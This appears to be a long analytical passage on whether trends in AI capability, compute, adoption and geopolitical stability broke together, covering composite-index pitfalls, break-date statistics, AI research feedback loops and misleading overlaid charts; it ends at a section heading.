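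Talks between the United States and China, by contrast, suggest that tensions are easing. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints nearly identical statements from the two sides, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the governments also agreed on $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts and extended their trade truce by two months beyond November 10.

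The channel could prevent an accident from turning into a crisis, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other and the victims mistook it for a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would still have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to concede much.

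The talks continued. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the two countries had established the new dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, and said they were setting up the direct channel.

The talks suggest slightly more stability between the United States and China than a year earlier, though a two-month truce is short and the rivalry over chips continues. The worst recent violence, in Ukraine and Sudan, has other causes. The relationship most closely tied to AI was therefore improving a little in late 2026, while AI capability was still rising fast. If faster AI progress were already making relations between the leading AI powers deteriorate faster, one would expect this relationship to have been getting worse.

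## Combining unlike series into one index

No published index appears to combine all four series, so testing the argument's second premise means looking at how someone would build one. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its ten steps run from defining what to measure to charting the result. Most of the advice concerns ranking countries, and the handbook leaves a fuller treatment of data over time to future editions. Anyone looking for a break in the trend therefore has to check, at each step, whether the choice made there could bend a line that was straight in the data.

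### Before any arithmetic

The first step is to define what the index measures, because that determines whether stability is added or subtracted. Falling stability raises an index of upheaval but lowers an index of progress. Suppose that, on the common scale, capability starts rising faster and stability starts falling faster by the same amount. The upheaval index would show an acceleration, but the progress index, built from the same data, would show none because the two changes cancel out.

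The OECD complains that composite indices too often mix inputs with outputs, such as research spending with the number of new products. Compute is an input to capability, and capability is one reason people take up AI. An index that combines compute, capability and diffusion can therefore count one change up to three times, which looks like broad agreement among the series.

The series also have gaps. Epoch AI scores a model after its release, Uppsala's researchers count conflicts once a year, and Microsoft's estimates of worldwide AI use cover only a few recent periods. The simplest solution is to average whatever data exist at each date, but this can make the index speed up when none of its series does. Suppose one series rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over six years, while another has no data until year 3, when it starts at 0 and rises in a straight line to 1 by year 6. The average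 gains 0.17 in each of the first two years, loses 0.08 in the third, and gains 0.25 in each of the last three. It therefore rises 50% faster at the end than at the start.

A more elaborate method, regression imputation, estimates the missing values of one series from other series that correlate with it. If an analyst uses compute to fill gaps in diffusion this way, any bend in compute will reappear in diffusion, and the two will seem to have changed at the same date. The OECD warns that tests on imputed data give p-values that are too small, because the estimates are counted as observations. Multiple imputation reduces the problem by filling each gap with several plausible values and repeating the analysis for each.

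None of this helps much when values are missing because of their size, and no statistical test can detect that from the data alone. This may be true of training compute, because the undisclosed figures probably include the largest.

### A break made by scaling

Min-max normalisation is a popular way to put unlike series on a common scale. It subtracts a series' lowest value from each observation and divides the result by the difference between the series' highest and lowest values, so every series runs from 0 to 1.

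Suppose training compute starts at 1 and quadruples every year for six years, while a capability score rises by 8 points a year. Neither changes pace. The table shows their equally weighted average after each is scaled from 0 to 1.

| Year | Compute | Gain in scaled compute | Gain in scaled score | Gain in the average | Gain in the average, using the logarithm of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
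| 1 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.167 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.012 | 0.167 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.047 | 0.167 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.188 | 0.167 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.750 | 0.167 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The break in the index comes entirely from using raw compute, which makes the index gain more in the sixth year than in the first four years combined. If the index uses the logarithm of compute instead, it gains the same amount every year.

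The break also moves to the latest year with each update, as long as both series continue at their old pace. The OECD points out that min-max scaling is unstable when a new year of data arrives, because the new value may change the maximum, and the builder then has to recalculate the whole index. If a seventh year is added at the old pace, the gain in year 6 shrinks from 0.46 to 0.17, and year 7 gains 0.45.

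Other common normalisations don't necessarily help. Z-scores, which subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, only shift and stretch each series, so the index still gains more than five times as much in the last year as in the first. Replacing each value with its rank turns any series that rises every year into a straight line, which removes a real break along with the false one. Yearly percentage changes turn compute into a constant 300 percent, but the percentage change in the capability score depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

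Each series should be on a scale where a steady pace looks like a straight line. Compute needs a logarithm, but the ECI doesn't, because taking the logarithm of an ECI that rises by the same number of points each year would make steady progress look like a slowdown. The share of people who use AI needs log-odds and a guess at the ceiling. Geopolitical stability has no obvious transformation, because most of its measures don't grow steadily.

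### Weights as exchange rates

The next choice is how much each series counts. Many builders use equal weights, which the OECD stresses is still a choice of weights. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, survey six ways to set weights. They ask builders to make the weights explicit enough for the public to debate, because weights determine how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another.

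*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) uses the term "mashup index" for a composite index whose maker chooses the components and weights with little or no guidance from theory or practice. Gross domestic product is also a composite, but it weights goods by their market prices, which gives economists a reason for the weights and a way to argue about them. There are no market prices for weighting wars against AI benchmark scores.

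Ravallion's main example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Its formula implies a value in money for an extra year of life. Ravallion calculated that in the 2010 version this value was about 50 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that lengthened the average life in Zimbabwe by a year but reduced each person's annual income by 51 cents would therefore have lowered the country's score. He doubts that the index's creators intended this, and thinks they never looked at the values their formula implied.

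The worked example also has an exchange rate. If the index uses raw compute, 8 capability points always count as much as 683 units of compute, which is 683 times the compute in use at the start but only a sixth of the amount in use six years later. Using the logarithm of compute makes 8 points always count as much as one quadrupling, which is at least a consistent rule.

The same calculation with real data shows how odd a four-series index would be. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of armed conflicts between states rose from 2 to 8. The record ECI score rose from GPT-4's 125.8 in March 2023 to Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0 in November 2025. Min-max scaling and equal weights, both common defaults, would make one more conflict between states count as much as 4.7 ECI points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Hardly anyone would defend that rate if they had to state it.

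Weighting every series equally also gives more weight to subjects with more series. Suppose an index has three measures of capability and one each of compute, diffusion and stability, and that all six rise equally fast on the common scale. If capability's pace doubles, the index's pace rises by 50 percent. With one measure per subject, it would rise by 25 percent. The apparent size of the break therefore depends on how many capability measures exist, and there are far more of them than counts of wars.

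Changing the weights partway through can create a break in the index that neither series contains. Suppose two series start at the same level, one rising by 0.1 a year and the other by 0.2, so their simple average rises by 0.15. After year 3, the index's builder decides the faster series has become more important and raises its weight from 50 to 80 percent. The index jumps by 0.27 in year 4 and then rises by 0.18 a year, which is both a level shift and a slope change. The OECD accepts changing weights when the purpose is to set priorities, but sees a case for keeping them fixed when the purpose is to track developments over time.

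### Sums, products and true zeros

An arithmetic mean lets a high value in one series make up for low values elsewhere. In an example from the OECD, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root, gives 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. An arithmetic index of the four trends could rise sharply because of compute alone, and nobody could tell from the index that the other three had barely moved.

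*Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (Ebert and Welsch 2003) shows that the choice of mean also has to suit the units. Suppose the temperature in Berlin is 20°C on May 15 and 30°C on June 1, while in New York it is 81.5°F and then 64.4°F. The average of the raw numbers falls from 50.75 to 47.20. If New York's figures are converted to Celsius, the average rises from 23.75 to 24, so the direction of the trend depends on the units used.

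Converting everything to one unit works for temperatures but not for quantities that have no unit in common. Some of those can be multiplied instead of added, so that the choice of units doesn't change the ranking. In another of Ebert and Welsch's examples, one body of water contains 0.08 milligrams of phosphorus and 0.12 grams of suspended matter per litre, and a second contains 0.14 milligrams and 0.09 grams. The sums are 0.20 and 0.23, so the second looks dirtier. With both pollutants in milligrams, the sums are 120.08 and 90.14, and the first looks dirtier. The product ranks the second as dirtier with either unit, because switching from grams to milligrams multiplies both products by a thousand.

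A geometric mean is also useful for studying growth because it grows at a constant rate when its components do. If one quantity grows fourfold a year and another twofold, their geometric mean grows 2.8-fold every year, whereas their sum accelerates towards fourfold growth, as the combined revenue of AI developers did. But a geometric mean requires a true zero, meaning a point at which there is none of the quantity. Compute, users and deaths have a true zero, but the ECI, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, doesn't.

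The ECI's percentage growth depends heavily on the scale. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, a rise of 15 percent. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the same models score 1.81 and 2.65, a rise of 46 percent. A geometric mean of the ECI and compute would therefore depend on the scale used, and so would an index built by the common practice of setting each series to 100 in its first year. Min-max scaling the series before multiplying them causes a different problem. It sets each series' lowest value to 0, so the index falls to zero whenever any one series is at its minimum.

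Converting the series to ranks removes their units but doesn't fully solve the problem of combining them. *Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) approaches the problem through social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's rankings into one. The field's best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, is that no method of combining rankings has all the properties one would want.

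In an OECD example, removing the last-placed country from an index reverses the order of the others. Seven indicators rank four countries, and each country gets three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Countries A, B, C and D score 13, 12, 11 and 6. When D is removed and the points are recalculated, A scores 6, B scores 7 and C scores 8. If the index ranked years instead of countries, adding or dropping an unremarkable year could change which of the other years appears most extreme.

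### Does the break survive other choices?

Many of the choices in building an index are debatable, so the OECD recommends sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the index with different choices. The builder leaves out one series at a time, changes the normalisation and the type of mean, and draws random weights thousands of times. Studies of country indices usually report how much the rankings change. A study claiming a regime change in the trends would instead report how much the date and size of the break change.

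Many builders check their index only by calculating its correlation with another version, which is a poor test. The World Bank's Doing Business index had a correlation of 0.982 with a version that used statistically estimated weights, yet Ravallion found that one country fell from about 50th place to 80th. The test is even weaker for trends, because any two rising lines correlate strongly. In the worked example, the index with the dramatic break and the index without one have a correlation of 0.93.

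Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, offer a stricter test. They start from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component and ask whether a country's improvement on the Human Development Index holds for the weights within those limits. For a weighted average, the same idea works for changes of pace. Let Δᵢ be the change in the yearly gain of series i after some date, on the common scale, and wᵢ its weight. The change in the yearly gain of the whole index is

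w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄.

If one series speeds up and another slows down, whoever builds the index can make it accelerate or slow down by choosing the weights. If only one series speeds up and the rest stay steady, the index accelerates as long as that series has a positive weight.

That second case is close to what the separate records show for 2024. The ECI rose 1.85 times as fast after April 2024 as before, while compute grew at roughly the same pace. If diffusion and stability had also kept their pace, and all four series had been rising equally fast on the common scale before April, an index with equal weights would have sped up by 21 percent. An index that gave capability half the weight would have sped up by 43 percent. Someone who saw only the index might conclude that all four series had accelerated slightly, when only capability had accelerated.

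Even a carefully built index can't support the claim that all four series changed pace. It adds no information on that question beyond what the four series already contain, and it hides which of them changed pace. Ravallion raises a similar doubt about what mashup indices add to a "dashboard", which shows the components side by side.

### One quantity or four

Combining series adds information when they are all imperfect measures of the same thing. If four measures have independent errors of equal size, their average has an error half as large. The ECI is such an index because it treats every benchmark as a measure of one underlying capability. Ho and colleagues checked that assumption by comparing predicted scores with real ones. The fit was fairly good, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

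Compute and the number of wars measure different things, so compute can rise while wars decline without either figure being wrong. By contrast, when two benchmarks disagree about which model is better, at least one of them is a poor guide to general capability. Averaging compute with the number of wars cancels no error and hides the difference between their trends.

Statistical methods that choose the weights automatically don't solve this problem. The best known is principal component analysis, which gives each series a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then finds the weighted combination that varies most, called the first component. If four series all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for (1 + 3r)/4 of their total variation, which is a quarter when r is 0 and all of it when r is 1. Ravallion warns against using the method mechanically,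 because it makes sense only if the series all stand for the same hidden quantity.

The method is especially misleading when the series have trends. Suppose four unrelated series each rise by one unit a year, with independent random errors of about one unit. Over ten years, the correlation between any two of them is typically about 0.89 because both rise, and the first component accounts for about 92 percent of the variation. An analyst could get a similar result from training compute, house prices, the number of AI users and the height of a growing child, and wrongly conclude that a single force drives all four.

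Analysing yearly changes instead of levels works better because it removes the common upward trend. In a long record of unrelated series, the first component's share then falls to about a quarter, but in a short record it stays higher by chance. The OECD advises against such methods when the sample is small compared with the number of series.

The OECD also lists as a weakness that the method gives little weight to a series that doesn't move with the others. Suppose compute, capability and diffusion have correlations of 0.9 with one another and no correlation with a measure of instability. The first component will weight the three AI series equally and give instability a weight of zero, yet it will still account for 70 percent of the variation in all four. The builder could then present it as an index of four trends, even though it leaves out instability.

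A dynamic factor model also describes how the common element develops over time. Let g be the growth of series i in quarter t, measured on whatever scale makes a steady pace constant. Then

gᵢₜ = mᵢ + λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ, with fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Here m is the series' average growth, f is the common factor, the loading λ is how strongly the series responds to that factor, and e covers everything specific to the series. In the second equation, φ sets how much the factor persists from one quarter to the next, and u is the new shock each quarter. The model can combine monthly, quarterly and yearly data because it estimates the factor from whatever observations exist at each date.

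This is probably the fairest way to look for a regime change in a single number. A real change would appear as a lasting rise in f, with substantial loadings on all four series. If f rose but the loading on stability was close to zero, the claim about four series would still fail.

The obstacle is the small amount of data. Fitting even a basic version means estimating thirteen numbers (four averages, four loadings, four error sizes and φ) before testing for a break. Four years of quarterly data on four series provide at most 64 observations, and a yearly count of conflicts would supply only four of the sixteen quarterly values it needs. The model will also estimate a common factor whether or not one exists, so the loadings and their margins of error matter more than the factor's estimated curve.

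### Three composites in use

The Leading Economic Index of the Conference Board, an American business research group, avoids most of these faults. It combines ten series that tend to turn before the wider economy does, such as building permits, new claims for unemployment benefit and share prices. The Conference Board uses monthly changes instead of levels, and adjusts them so that the most volatile series don't dominate the total. The index is designed specifically to anticipate turning points in the business cycle, so anyone can compare it with past recessions.

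The Conference Board's index still gave a false alarm when it fell through 2022. The Board warned of a recession, but none came in 2023 or 2024. One common explanation is that several of the ten series concern manufacturing, which was weak while spending on services kept growing. If so, the choice of series was at fault, although the same series had worked well in earlier decades. An index of the four trends would be much harder to trust, because there are no past regime changes of this kind to show how often it gives false alarms.

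IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, like the Doomsday Clock, is set by judgement. IMD's researchers started it at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and had moved it to 24 by February 2025 and 18 by March 2026. It moved about a minute a month closer to midnight at first and less than half a minute a month afterwards. Measured as a share of the time remaining, the pace also fell, from nearly 4 percent a month to about 2. This doesn't show that AI risk is growing more slowly, because the minutes have no fixed unit and the clock has to slow down if it is to keep running. At a minute a month, it would have reached midnight within two and a half years of its start.

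*Future Indices*, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), comes closer to combining technology with geopolitics. It breaks a broad scenario into measurable quantities, including measures of technology and of US-China relations, and uses a crowd of forecasters to predict where each is heading. The index combines these forecasts according to how far they depart from past trends.

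For testing whether the pace has changed, an index of departures from trend is much better than an index of levels. Zero means that a series is continuing as before, whichever series it is, and one that has always grown quickly doesn't raise the index by growing at its usual rate. The weights are still a matter of judgement, though. The forecasters also read the same news, so a dramatic month could lead them to raise all their estimates together. Such an index can show that people expect several trends to change at once, sometimes before any of them has.

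## Whether the changes share a date and a cause

The argument's third premise is that the changes happened close together and that something connects them. This needs a separate check because an index combines the series and hides their individual dates. A shared date would be stronger evidence than any single break, because one odd model or one reworded survey question can distort a single series but not four unrelated ones in the same month.

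### Dating a break from several series

Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998), in *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, showed how to estimate one break date from several series at once. They applied the method to output growth in three European countries, and to the growth of consumption, investment and output in the United States. Each extra series that breaks at the same time narrows the margin of error around the date, because it adds observations from the months around the break. Extending the record over more years doesn't narrow the margin, because observations from years earlier or later hardly help to decide between two neighbouring months.

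If a series' monthly growth rate rises by one standard deviation of its usual month-to-month scatter, the large-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 11 months on either side of the estimated date. Combining four such series that share a date and have independent errors would narrow the interval to about three months on either side.

*Common breaks in means and variances for panel data* (Bai, 2010) extended the idea to large numbers of series. For each possible date, the method fits one average before it and another after it to every series, then adds up the squared errors. The estimated break is the date with the smallest total. In simulations with ten observations and a break after the fifth, the method often found the wrong date from a single series but found the right one every time from a hundred. The changes needn't have the same size or direction. For example, a jump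 in the oil price helps exporters and hurts importers. Falling stability could therefore share a break with rising capability.

The method returns a date whether or not the series really share one. The table gives made-up squared errors for three series.

| Break after month | Series A | Series B | Series C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | 15 | 21 | 50 |
| 18 | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |
| 24 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 37 |
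| 30 | 19 | 18 | 8 | 45 |

The best common date is month 18, with a total of 35. But series C fits much better with a break after month 30, and giving each series its own date lowers the total to 27. *Testing for common breaks in a multiple equations system* (Oka and Perron, 2018) provides a test of whether such an improvement is larger than chance would produce. If it is, the series probably broke at different times, and month 18 is a kind of average of their dates.

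A break can also come well after its cause. Bekaert, Harvey and Lumsdaine's *Dating the Integration of World Equity Markets* found that common breaks in financial series from developing markets usually came later than the official reforms. One cause could therefore produce breaks at different dates if it took longer to affect some series than others. But an analyst who can assume any delay can connect almost any two dates, so the assumed delay has to be based on knowledge of the process, such as the two years it takes to build a large data centre.

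*Bai Lumsdaine Stock REStud 1998*, a replication by the software company Estima, reports that a programming error put the break dates printed in the 1998 paper off by one period. In a yearly count of conflicts, an error that small would still move the break date by a year.

### The candidate dates

Nobody appears to have tested the four trends for a common break, and the data are probably too sparse for such a test. Instead, one can compare the dates when each trend appears to change.

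| Trend | Series | Candidate date | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | ECI | April 2024 | 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024 |
| Capability | METR's time horizon | October 2024 | margin of error unknown |
| Capability | Anthropic's AECI | October 2025 | start of METR's comparison, not an estimated break |
| Capability | TasteVal's compute multiplier | December 2025 | found by search; a second measure shows no break |
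| Compute | Training compute | about 2010 | clear change, year uncertain |
| Compute | Sales of AI chips | 2023 | a surge, with slower growth since |
| Diffusion | AI use by American firms | August 2024 | exploratory |
| Diffusion | ChatGPT's weekly users | October 2025 | a slowdown |
| Diffusion | Anthropic's revenue | early 2026 | faster growth for two quarters |
| Stability | Structural risk index | late 2000s | a gradual rise |
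| Stability | Newspaper-based risk index | early 2022 | a spike |
| Stability | Conflicts between states | 2024 to 2025 | yearly counts, too few to test |

These changes don't form a single event. The closest group of dates runs from April to October 2024 and includes the survey of American firms and both public measures of capability. The compute trend has no break in those months. The number of conflicts between states rose that year, but the count is yearly, so the rise can't be dated to a month.

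A looser group of changes runs from October 2025 to early 2026. Most of them concern Anthropic, and ChatGPT's user numbers changed in the opposite direction. A single event covering both groups would have to span two years, which is long enough to include many unrelated changes.

The oldest dates in the table show that two trends can change at about the same time without an obvious common cause. Training compute began to grow faster around 2010, within a few years of when structural geopolitical risk started to rise. The usual explanation for the faster growth in compute is the success of deep learning, which has no obvious connection with the rise in geopolitical risk.

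### How often chance would do as well

Suppose nothing connects the break dates of n series, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in a period of 60 months. Let d be the length of a shorter span as a share of that period, so d is 0.2 for twelve months. The chance that all n dates fall within some span of that length is

P = n·dⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)·dⁿ.

The first term reflects that any of the n dates can come first and the others must then follow within the span. The second term corrects for spans that would run past the end of the period. For four series and a twelve-month span, the probability is 4(0.2)³ − 3(0.2)⁴, or about 2.7 percent.

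| Number of dates | All within 6 months | All within 12 months | All within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 18% |

Only three of the dates in the table above can be placed within a year of one another with any precision: those for the ECI, the time horizon and American firms. They lie within about six months, which would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time if they were independent. Coincidence would be a poor explanation if four independent series had broken within a year, but the dates don't establish that.

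The ECI and the time horizon both measure capability, on mostly the same models, so their dates shouldn't count as independent. Counting capability once, by the ECI's date, leaves two dates about four and a half months apart. Two random dates would be that close about one time in seven.

Even that overstates the evidence for a shared date, because the survey of firms could have produced a date in only part of the 60 months. If the search could only find a break between January 2024 and September 2025, more than a third of the possible dates were at least as close to the ECI's as the one it found. Agreement this close would therefore be less than three times as likely with a real common event as by chance. The ECI's interval is also 17 months wide, so the true gap between the two breaks could be much longer. These estimates also don't account for the choice of which series to compare, which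 makes agreement even easier to find.

### How one fault could bend two measures

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon could come from the way both measures join easy tasks to hard ones.

Suppose the same gain in skill doubles the length of task a model can complete when the tasks are very short, but quadruples it when they are longer. If models improved steadily, their progress on METR's tasks would then seem to double in speed when they moved from the very short tasks to the longer ones. The record time horizon was still under ten minutes in April 2024, so the best models were moving beyond the very short tasks at about the time the trend steepened.

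The gap between models might well be wider on long tasks. On a one-step task, a model that gets 98 percent of steps right beats one that gets 95 percent right by three percentage points. If the task has ten steps and every one must succeed, their success rates are about 82 and 60 percent.

The ECI's separate slope for each benchmark accounts for some of this, but not for a change in what the benchmarks test. If the harder benchmarks added around 2024 tested more multi-step mathematics and programming, the index would have given those skills more weight just as developers were training models for them. Both measures would then have started rising faster in the same year without a matching change in general ability.

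With this kind of measurement fault, the best models would keep gaining points faster for as long as they stayed in the stretched part of the scale. The two years of rapid growth since 2024 are therefore not evidence against it.

WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that showed no acceleration, fits this explanation, though its early record is short. The jump in the ECI when reasoning models arrived fits it less well, because new models were then scored on largely the same tests as their predecessors. A better check would be to recalculate the ECI without the newer benchmarks and the time horizon without the short tasks. If both bends disappeared, only the survey of firms would remain in the 2024 group.

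### Revenue, compute and capability

Several mechanisms could connect the three AI trends even if their dates differ. The simplest is that revenue pays for compute, compute makes models more capable, and more capable models bring in more revenue. CFG describes a similar cycle, in which better hardware allows bigger models, which attract more investment.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each link in such a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If three links had elasticities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, a 1 percent gain in capability would lead to a further gain of about 0.5 percent. Without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers, growth keeps speeding up only if the loops together turn each gain into another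 at least as large. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

A feedback loop doesn't have to change the rate of growth. A company that always spends the same share of its revenue on chips can grow at a constant rate for years, with revenue, compute and capability all rising together. If the trend did break, one of the links in the loop must have become stronger, or something outside the loop must have sped up growth.

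If capability sped up in 2024, faster growth should have appeared first in revenue, then in spending, and finally in chips in working data centres, perhaps in 2026 or later. The combined revenue of AI developers did grow faster in 2025, though part of that came from adding together companies with different growth rates. The rise in computing rents in early 2026 also fits this order. But growth in chip capacity, the last step, had not sped up.

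Investors can shorten the delay by funding compute when they expect better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment, not revenue, pays for most of AI laboratories' spending. Investors may have acted on such expectations after ChatGPT's release, when chip sales surged in 2023. But training compute kept growing at its old rate, so faster compute growth can't explain why capability sped up a year later.

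### AI that speeds up AI research

The other loop runs through research. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which make the next models better still. Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for this loop to sustain its own acceleration as

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff, experiments and AI assistance. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1. Each unit of efficiency, measured in natural logarithms, adds about 6.5 ECI points, so tripling efficiency adds about seven. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15 percent more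 productive.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clearly measurable benefit. Staff at Anthropic later said that AI made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This works out to ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09, per ECI point. On these figures, the loop has a strength of about 0.56 and is not self-sustaining.

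Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else stayed the same, that rate would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent, which is below the estimate of 9 percent. But they think the fourfold gain in productivity is very likely too high. A twofold gain would reduce the 9 percent estimate to about 4 percent, which is below both thresholds.

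The effect of each point is probably growing as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

A loop below the self-sustaining threshold can still produce a lasting change of pace. If a company permanently raises its research effort by 1 percent and the loop has a strength of 0.56, the resulting better models add another 0.56 percent, the next round adds 0.32 percent, and the total approaches 2.3 percent. The same arithmetic applies to growth rates, so if the loop strengthened from almost nothing to 0.56, research effort could eventually grow 2.3 times as fast and stay at that rate, even without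 counting growth in training compute. That would be a slope change, so Anthropic could have roughly doubled its pace, as METR found, without a self-sustaining loop.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that a research loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop. The date of a break therefore isn't enough to show that the research loop caused it.

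It can, however, rule out the loop for 2024. If AI still gave engineers no clear benefit in early 2025, it can hardly have caused capability to speed up the year before. The loop is a much better explanation for the changes in late 2025 and 2026. The two groups of changes probably have different main causes, which counts against treating them as one event.

### Whether compute would hold the loop back

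In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research. They estimate that software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. In their model, this means that progress would keep accelerating even without more chips.

Eth and Davidson accept that two obstacles would slow progress, but think there are plausible ways round both. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model can take months. Better algorithms have already reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so a laboratory could keep fitting more of them into the same computing time.

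Cunningham and colleagues are less confident, because some algorithms may only help with more compute. In their extreme example, capability equals compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, algorithmic efficiency or compute. If compute stays at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also grows. They also suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and might find others if it stopped. It is hard to tell the two possibilities apart from past data.

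Each round of the loop also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't become infinite by a finite date unless that time rapidly approaches zero. If successive rounds take six months, three months, one and a half months and so on, infinitely many fit into a year. If every round takes six months, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

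AI could also speed up only part of the work. In another of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, training needs two processes that each take half the compute. If AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress would speed up for a while and then fall back towards its old rate, producing a gradual level shift rather than a lasting change of slope.

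Even a lasting acceleration might not speed up diffusion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The research loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become much better at making AI more efficient while hospitals and small firms adopt it no faster than before.

### Which link could reach geopolitics

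Rivalry between states could speed up the growth of compute by giving governments a reason to pay for data centres, or slow it by leading them to restrict chip sales. Restrictions may hardly affect the world total while chips are scarce, because other buyers can take the chips that China can't buy. The American controls of October 2022 came before the surge in chip sales, and no lasting change in the growth of training compute followed.

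The main link between AI and geopolitical stability is Taiwan. CFG explains that the island's chip industry has long discouraged war because so many economies depend on it. Export controls may weaken that protection by cutting China off from the most advanced chips, which leaves it with less to lose from a conflict. This could explain a future crisis, but not the changes in the conflict data so far. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine nine months before ChatGPT's release.

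AI could also make it harder for rivals to keep an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development by two countries, one of which starts six months behind. Chip capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. The time the lagging country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months two years later. The leading country therefore has less time to respond to cheating, and the monitoring needed to deter it becomes more expensive. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. The agreement would last nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two countries would have no reason to start one if monitoring cost twice as much.

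In Gan's example, whose figures are assumed for illustration, compute grows at a constant rate, yet cooperation breaks down suddenly when the response time falls below a threshold. A steady trend in AI could therefore cause an abrupt change in geopolitical stability, and looking for a shared date would miss the link because the compute series would contain no matching break. No pause agreement of this kind existed by late 2026, so the mechanism can't explain any change in stability up to then.

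## How overlaid trend lines mislead, and how to test them fairly

The argument's last premise is that nobody picked the series, dates or scales to get the result. This is hard to check from a finished chart, but we can work out how easily ordinary choices produce a shared upturn, and then look at how some well-known overlays were made.

### Upturns that come from the drawing

Shifting and stretching the vertical axes can make any two rising series start and end together, so matching ends are meaningless. Only the shape between the endpoints is informative, and that shape also depends on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic.

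The start date of a trend line determines which pace looks normal. METR's time horizon seems to double more than twice as fast when the trend starts in 2024 instead of 2019. An overlay that starts the time-horizon trend in 2024 but uses a longer record for compute will show capability outpacing its inputs, even if every number is correct.

Smoothing can make a sudden jump look like a gradual rise. Suppose a monthly series is steady at 100, then jumps permanently to 112. Its trailing 12-month average rises by one point a month for a year, which looks like a lasting change of pace until the rise stops. If a second series jumps nine months after the first, the two smoothed lines rise together for three months. With a 24-month average, they rise together for fifteen months, even though the jumps are still nine months apart.

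Many quantities also have several measures, such as the Ramp and Census figures for AI use by American firms. Someone who picks the steepest measure of each quantity can make a striking chart without altering any data.

### Picking four series out of twelve

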